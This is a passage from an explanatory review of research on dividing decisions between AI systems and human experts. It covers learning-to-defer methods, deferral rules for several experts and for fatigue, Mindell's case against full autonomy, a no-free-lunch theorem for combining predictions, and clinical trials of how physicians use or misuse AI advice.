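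*Regression Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for models that predict a number, and *Classification Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2020) did the same for models that choose between two categories. The model and the set of cases given to experts must be chosen together, because the best choice of each depends on the other. With 1,000 training cases, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide them. Both papers prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best division quickly. They instead use a shortcut that moves cases to the experts one at a time, with a guarantee on how far the result can fall short of the best. On medical data, classifiers trained to share the work outperformed both classifiers trained for full automation and people working alone.

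Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, extended the approach to neural networks. Training starts with a model built to decide every case. The procedure compares the model's loss with the expert's on each training case, assigns the experts the cases where they have the largest advantage, up to a cap on their workload, and retrains the model on the rest. It then repeats these steps with the new model. Under mild conditions every round lowers the total loss, but the process may stop at a division of cases that no small change would improve, even though a very different division might be better. In use, nobody yet knows the correct answer or what the expert would say, so a second model has to predict from the case itself whether the first model or an expert should decide it.

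The cap acts like a penalty on each review. If reviews carry no penalty but only 100 are available, the experts in the worked example should take only the unusual cases, as they would if each review carried a penalty of between 0.02 and 0.18 errors. Okati and colleagues also proved that retraining helps if the cases that go to experts were, on balance, pulling the model's settings in some direction, as the fourth patient pulled the predicted dose upward.

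Their work also shows that h(x) has to include noise. In the example of the four bail judges, a single judge's expected squared error is 150, so a machine with a squared error of 100 should be assigned the case. A developer who represented the judges by their average estimate, which has a squared error of 25, would wrongly send the case to a judge.

Sometimes the person decides which cases to hand to the algorithm, and can base that decision only on categories they recognise. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, prove that the person and algorithm together can perform better with an algorithm designed for this arrangement than with the algorithm that performs best on its own, by an arbitrarily large margin.

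### Learning when to defer

Most later work goes under the name "learning to defer" and often trains the model and the deferral rule together. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. The system has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer", and it takes the option with the highest score. Ideally, training would minimise the number of wrong final decisions, whoever made them. For each case that count is

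(1 − r(x)) · [machine wrong] + r(x) · [expert wrong]

where r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not, and each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The best possible system by this measure defers whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the machine's likeliest answer.

The number of errors changes in jumps, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it the same and doesn't show which adjustments would help. Developers instead use a smooth substitute that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020. For each training case, it rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high score. If the expert got that case right, it also rewards a high score for "defer".

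Suppose that for a certain kind of image, one diagnosis has a 70% probability and the other 30%, and the expert is right 88% of the time. Training pushes the scores for the two diagnoses and "defer" towards the ratio 70:30:88, or about 37%, 16% and 47% of the total. "Defer" has the highest score, so the system sends the image to the expert.

This method needs the expert's answer and the correct answer for the same cases. Hospitals can collect both for stored images, but selective labels often prevent courts from doing so. A hospital that has bought a finished algorithm may also be unable to retrain it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) therefore provides training losses with mathematical guarantees both for training the algorithm and the deferral rule together and for learning only the deferral rule.

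### Several experts with limited time

When several experts are available, the system must also choose which to ask. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that adding experts can harm training in practice, although an ideal system would never do worse with an extra expert because it could ignore the newcomer. They gave an image classifier a growing set of simulated dog-breed experts, each best at five different breeds. As the number of experts rose, both the classifier and the system as a whole became less accurate.

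This happens because the training loss has a separate "defer" output for each expert. With ten experts who are each right 88% of the time, the shares of the two diagnoses in the previous example shrink from 37% and 16% to about 7% and 3%. The difference becomes so small that the model has trouble learning which diagnosis is more likely. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding only one expert per training case, the one the model currently rates highest among those who answered correctly.

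Asking ten experts about every training case is also expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes methods that consult only some of them on each case. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, estimate experts' strengths from a small sample of their past decisions, with as few as two examples per category. However, they tested this with simulated experts on images of things like clothes and traffic signs.

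Experts may be short of time on a particular afternoon even if they have enough over the week. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the cost of a review depend on the queue. If at most one case leaves the queue in each period, the expected cost of waiting grows roughly with the square of the queue's length, so it is nearly four times as high for a backlog of 20 as for a backlog of 10. The threshold for deferring a case to an expert rises with the backlog. In the worked example, the machine would take the hard cases when the experts were busy, and even the unusual ones once the queue had pushed the cost of another review above 0.18 errors. A hospital could thus be right to automate every case on a crowded afternoon but not the next morning, when the queue is shorter.

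Saketos and colleagues also face a version of the selective-labels problem, because nobody checks the machine's answers in the cases it handles alone. If the machine looked reliable early on by luck, the system would stop sending similar cases for review, and its errors there would go undetected. Their method therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy and raises it only as reviews come in. The method also assumes that the experts are always right.

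*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that an expert's accuracy doesn't depend on workload. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical number. In the paper's simulation, as the system sends the expert more cases, the expert's accuracy first rises as they warm up and later falls. The system learns to account for this while keeping the expert's workload between a minimum and a maximum.

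*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the pool of experts change, as it does when clinicians' shifts begin and end. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each expert a separate long-run capacity limit while the system is still learning who is good at what. Much of the work on fatigue and new experts relies on simulation, so it is better evidence about the algorithms than about what would happen in a clinic.

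### Mindell's argument against full autonomy

The allocation rule treats full automation as one possible result of a calculation. David Mindell, a historian and electrical engineer at MIT, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full automation is the wrong goal, and he summarised the argument in an interview with IEEE Spectrum. He wants engineers to aim for a "perfect five" on a scale of automation from 1 to 10, where people and machines collaborate and a person can turn the autonomy up when it helps.

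Much of Mindell's evidence is historical. He says Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated than American ones, mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced. NASA's digital computers allowed the Apollo astronauts to have a more nuanced role. Mindell concludes that the most automated technology is not necessarily the most advanced. His book has 30 to 40 examples, and he says that in every one, "autonomy gets tempered by human judgment and experience".

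He also argues that full autonomy assumes engineers have completely understood the task and its surroundings before the trip begins. People on the spot notice things that nobody foresaw, and they constantly make small corrections. These corrections are easy to overlook because nobody records the accidents they prevent.

The argument about foresight raises a serious difficulty for the allocation rule. The rule needs an estimate of m(x) for every kind of case, and the most dangerous kinds may be missing from the data. In the worked example, the machine's 30% failure rate on unusual cases was already known, but a carmaker cannot measure the failure rate for events it has never thought of. This is a good reason to assume a higher loss for the machine in unfamiliar conditions, or to keep it out of them. It is a weaker reason to expect the best arrangement to lie in the middle of the scale, because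 experts may also handle unfamiliar events badly.

The historical evidence is less persuasive. Apollo was an advanced system that gave people more to do, but a more automated Apollo might have been just as safe. Astronauts and airline pilots are also few and highly trained, unlike motorists. And some tasks, such as operating a passenger lift, have been fully automated without much regret.

In 2015 Mindell asked who had demonstrated a safer, fully autonomous car, and nobody had. He expected such cars in niches like college campuses, military bases and Disney World. Driverless taxis now carry passengers on city streets, so crash records can help answer his question. His claim that machines always work within human arrangements is better supported. The remote worker who recognises the empty bag for a driverless car supplies the kind of judgment he means.

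The rule also leaves out collaboration on a single case, as when a driver and a car both steer, but it is easy to extend. If s(x) is the expected loss when human and machine work together, and that also costs c, the organisation should choose the option with the smallest of m(x), h(x) + c and s(x) + c. Full automation is then right only if m(x) is the smallest for every kind of case. The extended rule allows Mindell's "perfect five" to be the best choice but doesn't guarantee it.

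### Experts who change with their cases

Adding up losses case by case assumes that giving one case to the machine does not affect how well the expert handles the next. Developers usually make this assumption. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, notes that its analysis does not cover changes in expert behaviour.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested the assumption, first by looking at which cases deferral systems pass on to people. In one collection of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three systems deferred about a tenth of all the images, but between 38% and 48% of those that showed a collapsed lung. People who work with such a system therefore see a very different mix of cases than they did before.

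The researchers then studied the effect of an uneven mix on 226 online participants, who classified 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Some saw equal numbers of each, while others saw a set in which 90% were of one kind. Participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw an even mix. Those who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies also did worse on the non-smooth ones.

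Average accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either uneven mix, but the mix had no statistically significant overall effect. It did affect which kind of galaxy people got wrong. Participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies correctly classified 86% of the rare non-smooth ones, so they seem to have answered "non-smooth" too often. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that a long run of identical answers made people doubt their judgment, as it does in multiple-choice exams.

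Sorting galaxies online without feedback is very different from radiology, and professionals might adapt better. They might also err in the opposite direction, since people tend to miss rare things in visual searches such as airport screening. Either way, h(x) depends on which other cases the expert sees, and may also change over time through fatigue or loss of practice.

This objection weakens the limiting-case view more than Mindell's does. In the worked example, the experts' error rate of 12% on unusual cases might come from a period when they handled all 1,000 cases. Suppose it rises to 35% when they get only the unusual ones. Even with free reviews, the split then produces 7 + 20 + 35 = 62 errors. The machine alone makes 57 and the experts alone make 56, so this split is worse than either full automation or none. A changed caseload can also help the experts, as it did with the retinal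 photographs, where each remaining image received more opinions. An organisation cannot know which effect it will get unless it measures its experts on the mix of cases they would receive.

### Handovers

Handing over a case causes losses that a single figure for c can obscure. A radiologist can open a deferred mammogram an hour later and have all the same information, but a driver who takes over from a car may have only seconds to work out where the other vehicles are and what the car was doing. In the driver's case, h(x) should be the loss of someone who has just been interrupted, which may be much higher than that of someone who was driving all along. In the worked example, an interruption that adds 13 percentage points to the expert's error rate on unusual cases eliminates the whole gain from sharing.

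The rule still applies if the organisation uses the right numbers, but it may then be better to divide the work into larger pieces. A machine could drive whole trips on certain roads and a person whole trips on others, with no handover while the vehicle is moving. Driving would be fully automated on the machine's roads, although people and machines would still share the work across the transport system as a whole.

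### The no-free-lunch theorem

The allocation rule also assumes that someone can estimate whether the expert or the algorithm is more likely to be right about a given case. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that it is not safe to simply follow the more confident of the two, even if both confidence reports are honest and accurate.

Accurate confidence here means calibration. A predictor is calibrated if 90% of the cases to which it gives a 90% probability turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. In the following invented example, a physician and a program each assess the same 20 patients for a disease.

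| Program's estimate | Physician's estimate | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 9 | 2 |

Both are calibrated. Each gives ten patients an estimate of 90%, and nine of those ten are ill. Each gives the other ten an estimate of 20%, and two of those are ill. If each diagnoses the disease when its estimate is above 50%, each is correct for 17 of the 20 patients.

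The program and the physician disagree about two patients. For each, one puts the chance of disease at 90% and the other at 20%. Following the more confident estimate means diagnosing the disease in both patients, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. Both diagnoses are wrong, and the total falls to 16 correct, fewer than the program or the physician gets alone. Averaging the estimates gives 55% for these patients and leads to the same mistakes.

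Peng and colleagues call a rule for combining predictions reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate participant, whatever the cases are like. This requirement is weak, but they prove that the only rules that meet it follow the same participant every time, except that a rule may switch to another participant who is completely certain. The exception holds because a calibrated prediction of 100% is always right. A calibrated prediction of 95% is right in 95 cases out of 100 overall, but it could still be wrong in every case where the other participant disagrees.

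The exception allows limited collaboration, in which one side decides and the other corrects only obvious errors. Meehl's broken leg comes close to such a case, but clinicians tend to see too many exceptions, so they would have to be very strict about what counts as certain.

The theorem is about the worst case. Any rule that really combines predictions does worse than everyone involved on some set of cases, but it may do well on most others. The theorem also covers only fixed rules that use nothing except the stated probabilities. If the hospital recorded both sides' estimates and the outcomes, it might learn that patients on whom they disagree are usually healthy. Diagnosing no disease in those patients would then achieve complementarity, with 18 correct answers out of 20.

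Combining judgments can also improve accuracy when their errors are independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is more often right than wrong and they err independently. A hospital cannot count on independent errors, because a physician and a program that examine the same image may both miss the same faint tumour.

The theorem is no objection to learning to defer, which uses the kind of joint record that the theorem leaves out. An organisation without such a record must always follow the machine or always follow the expert, apart from corrections by someone who is certain, if it wants to know that it will be at least as accurate as the weaker of the two. To justify any mix, it needs to have both judge the same cases and then find out who was right.

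## Giving experts statistical advice that corrects their errors

In most hospitals and courts that use algorithms, the expert sees the algorithm's output and then decides, instead of a fixed rule combining the two judgments. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out success with this approach, because a physician can use facts about the patient beyond the two stated probabilities. But the result depends on how well the physician weighs the algorithm's advice.

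### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and people did with the system's help. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's output.

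The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
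| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but on average they still did worse than the better of the two, person or algorithm, working alone. The typical experiment therefore found augmentation but not complementarity. The results differed sharply depending on which was better alone. When it was the person, the combination did better than either, but when it was the algorithm, the combination did worse than the algorithm alone.

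One set of experiments in the collection allows a clear comparison between tasks because it used the same interface and pool of participants for each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

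That may be true, but people's starting accuracy also explains part of the split. Advice raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on hotel reviews and only 9 on birds. But the hotel reviewers started 18 points behind the AI, so even the larger gain left them short of complementarity. The bird-watchers started ahead of the AI, so any improvement was enough to achieve it.

The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where the average loss against the better of the two was slightly larger, at −0.27. For open-ended tasks such as writing, the average was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The collection ends in June 2023, so it contains little about physicians who use large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

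### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggested grades were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

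The drop is large, but it doesn't prove that the radiologists trusted the program too much. Anyone who gives advice some weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and will gain when it is right. The experiment can't show whether wrong suggestions hurt accuracy more than correct ones helped, because every reading came with a suggestion and there were no unaided readings to compare. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may also have given the radiologists more confidence in the program than it deserved.

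An advisory program can mislead by missing something as well as by raising a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which mammogram readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so at least some of the harm came before they weighed any evidence.

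Experience protected readers better in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. An AI program falsely marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the program, but only 23% with its false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. But the study had only nine readers, and each group's figures are based on 30 readings.

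Teaching physicians about AI does not seem to be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which erroneous advice still misled physicians with this training.

### Leaving good advice unused

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known example of the opposite failure. In late 2023, the trial randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose difficult cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

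Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range of −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

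All 22 physicians in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had used the model. Some may have read a good answer and kept their own, but others may never have received a good answer. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model and gave it each case in full, while the physicians typed whatever questions occurred to them. Of the group's 25 physicians, 16 had never used such a model before the study, had tried one only once, or used one less than once a month. The grading may also have favored the model, because it rewarded complete lists of findings, which language models produce easily.

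These explanations call for different remedies. Physicians who reject good answers need better reasons to accept them, but if they aren't getting good answers, the hospital can write the model's instructions for them. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomized trial prompted by this result, took the second approach and gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis together.

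### Counting shared evidence twice

An expert can also misuse good advice by treating the algorithm as an independent source when its advice is based on evidence the expert has also seen. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For each patient, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both.

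The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the clinical history did. The AI had never used the history, so the radiologists had useful information that it lacked, and complementarity should have been within reach. (The researchers took the average judgment of five senior chest radiologists as the correct answer. Those five had read the histories too, which may make the histories look a little more useful than they are.)

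To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates with and without the AI. They modelled the final judgment as

log(final odds) = b · log(AI's evidence) + d · log(radiologist's own odds)

Odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. If someone reasons correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the person counts only the evidence in the AI's output that they had not already taken from the X-ray. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view (b was smaller than d), and they treated all its evidence as new.

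Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone examines the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80%. The program also reports 80%, but it has detected only the same shadow, so its report adds no information and the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies 4 by 4 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If the radiologist also gives the report half the weight that new evidence would deserve, it multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4, and the result is 8 to 1, or 89%.

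In this example the two mistakes partly cancel out. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to trust the program more without teaching them about the overlap, their estimate would move further from the truth. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the program alone cannot make an assisted radiologist worse than an unassisted one, but that ignoring the overlap can.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found underweighting outside radiology, in an experiment where participants received recommendations rather than probabilities from an AI that was often more accurate than they were. Underweighting is consistent with the results of Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists in both studies moved towards the program's answer, and someone who moves too little on average can still make a mistake whenever the program does.

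### Newer trials with physicians

Later trials of language models have found more benefit than Goh and colleagues did. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomized 92 physicians to use GPT-4 or conventional sources on five cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case.

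*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that was closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, a program built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the program and 74.6% with it.

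The gain is smaller and less certain if only the first diagnosis counts, with 57% correct using the program and 47.8% without it. When the program's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave that wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% if they did not, although this difference could be due to chance. The unassisted physicians had no reference sources, unlike those in the trial by Goh and colleagues, so the comparison favours the program. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the program.

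Cusacovich and colleagues think the recent trials suggest that gains depend more on training, or on a procedure designed for collaboration, than on access to a model. All of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models far outperform. Stronger models give better advice, but they also raise the score that a physician and model must reach together to beat the model alone.

Trials with real patients provide stronger evidence, but for a narrower kind of advice. During a colonoscopy, a program can mark possible growths on the live video while the endoscopist decides what to remove. Sánchez reports a randomized trial of 685 patients in which such a program raised the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Much of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas,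 and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

Sánchez concludes that advice has improved physicians' detection of things in images but not their open-ended diagnoses, though the conclusion about diagnoses is based only on the trial by Goh and colleagues. One plausible reason for the difference is that advice about images is much easier to check. An endoscopist can look at the marked spot straight away, while a physician who receives an unexpected diagnosis may have to rethink the whole case. The colonoscopy trials compared assisted endoscopists only with unassisted ones, so they show augmentation but cannot show complementarity.

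### Judging before or after seeing the advice

An organisation has to decide when its experts see the algorithm's advice. If they record their own judgment first, they cannot anchor on the algorithm's answer, and the organisation can later check whether the expert or the algorithm was right when they disagreed. But experts may then defend their first answer because they have committed to it.

The danger looks real in data that Campagner and colleagues assembled from seven studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an algorithm's answer, and then made a final decision. In five of the studies, clinicians who had been wrong at first accepted a correct suggestion less than half the time. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans accepted only 16% of the suggestions that would have corrected their errors. The two exceptions, at 77% and 81%, were the only studies that used a real AI system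 instead of a simulated one, so perhaps the clinicians found the real advice more believable. None of the studies had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much of this reluctance came from diagnosing first.

Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it, while others saw the AI's estimates the first time they read a patient's X-rays. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. Having experts judge first therefore seems useful mainly because it leaves a record of their unaided judgment. It has not been shown to correct either underweighting or double-counting.

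### Recommendations, probabilities and highlighted facts

Advice can be a recommended decision, a probability, or a selection of facts about the case. A probability seems best when experts must weigh different harms, because it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. But the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues received probabilities and still combined them badly with what they knew.

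A wrong risk estimate can mislead doctors as badly as a wrong recommendation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. Wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. Residents in their first three years of training chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their last two years did about equally well either way, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

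The junior residents had less confidence in the wrong estimates than in the right ones, with median ratings of 3 and 4 out of 5, but they often followed the wrong ones anyway. The senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1. They were protected by knowing enough to notice an implausible number, which is a problem for using advice to make up for a lack of expertise.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found that giving an applicant a higher algorithmic score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission. The field experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university, and admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each one. The researchers had built two equally accurate models, which gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and chose at random which model's score the officers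 saw.

This is reassuring for applicants, since an arbitrary choice between two models did not decide whether they were admitted. It also suggests that the score, or at least its exact value, had little effect on the decisions. The models predicted whom the university would have admitted in the past, which experienced officers already know how to judge. The officers therefore had less reason to defer to the model than a physician would if it predicted a disease.

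Highlighting facts is the least tested of the three. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) proposes that an algorithm pick out the few facts in a long file that matter most for the case and leave the prediction to the expert. The expert can check each highlighted fact and combine it with knowledge the algorithm lacks. Because the algorithm only selects from the file, it can't invent facts, but it can mislead the expert by leaving something out.

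The best selection of facts depends on how the expert interprets it. A "sophisticated" reader infers something from what the algorithm left out, such as that an unmentioned test result was probably normal. A "naive" reader takes each fact at face value and fills in the rest with a best guess. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones arbitrarily badly, and they recommend designing for naive readers. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same ten facts for every home. It also beat showing all 43 available facts, because some of them misled the simulated reader. No experts took part, so the result justifies a trial with physicians or caseworkers but doesn't show what they would do.

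### Showing confidence and giving explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that telling people how confident an algorithm was, or why it reached its answer, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Designers often assume that this information helps experts rely on an algorithm more sensibly.

Showing experts how confident a program is will probably help little. Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not show whether the expert or the program is right when they disagree, as the example of the physician and the program with 20 patients demonstrated. People also seem to misread a lack of confidence. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's estimates improved diagnoses when they were close to 0% or 100% and made them worse when they were in between. The radiologists could see that the AI was unsure, but they still moved away from judgments they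 should have kept. The harm was greatest among radiologists who were confident before they saw the estimate, even though they should have found it easiest to avoid.

A newer study supports giving experts explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

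Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate advice rather than better explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers, and it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. It kept an advantage in a separate analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct.

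Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but their data on wrong advice support this only weakly. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain answer, and 80% with the list of possible diagnoses. The list may have given them the impression that somebody had already considered the alternatives, even though physicians make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one idea too early.

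### Staying silent when the algorithm is unsure

If uncertain estimates do harm, the simplest remedy is to withhold them. Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental results to calculate, given the AI's estimate for each case, whether it was best to leave the case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who saw the estimate, or to a radiologist who did not. As in the allocation rule, the calculation added the harm from errors to the cost of the radiologist's time.

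If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, it would be best to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and to show radiologists its estimate in all the others, since extra information could only help them. For the actual radiologists, most cases were best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI, and advice was rarely the best option. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separate roles for AI systems and radiologists, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

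Nobody in the experiment worked under such an arrangement, however. A radiologist who knows that the program shows an estimate only when its confidence is high may take a missing estimate to mean that the image is normal. The eye-tracking study suggests that this would be dangerous, because readers searched less carefully when the program had missed the cancer. A program that withholds its estimate should therefore display a message that it has no reliable answer. Guo and Spiess's naive and sophisticated readers would also respond differently to a missing estimate, and a hospital can't tell in advance which kind it employs.

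### Formal conditions for complementarity

Campagner and colleagues prove that the two conditions for complementarity are necessary and sufficient as long as the expert never departs from an answer that the algorithm shares. The expert must accept more good corrections than bad ones and reject more bad advice than good. They also show that only one condition needs checking when it is clear whether the expert or the algorithm is more accurate. If the algorithm is more accurate, the pair achieves complementarity if and only if more than half of the expert's overrides are right.

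The following table applies this test to the seven clinical studies. The last three columns come from Campagner and colleagues' counts of individual decisions.

| Task | Expert alone | Algorithm alone | Expert with algorithm | Good corrections accepted | Bad advice rejected | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% | 41% |
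| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% | 39% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% | 83% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% | 79% |

Only the last three studies achieved complementarity. As in the meta-analysis, the successes came where the experts were at least as accurate as the algorithm. The spinal X-ray study had by far the largest gain, but it used only 12 images. The simpler theorem doesn't cover this study because its orthopedists sometimes changed answers that they and the algorithm had agreed on. A more general version allows for such changes and requires the net gain from corrections to exceed the net loss from them.

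The four failures occurred because the experts rejected most of the algorithm's good advice as well as the bad. They rejected between 85% and 91% of the bad advice, a higher share than in two of the three successes. Campagner and colleagues call these failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts show that the experts overrode it freely.

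The problem grows as algorithms improve, even if experts behave as before. If the algorithm is right in nine of every ten disagreements, an expert who always spots its one mistake must also accept more than eight of the nine good corrections, or about 89%, for the pair to beat the algorithm. The highest acceptance rate in the table is 81%. If the algorithm were right in only half of the disagreements, the same expert would need to accept only some of the good corrections.

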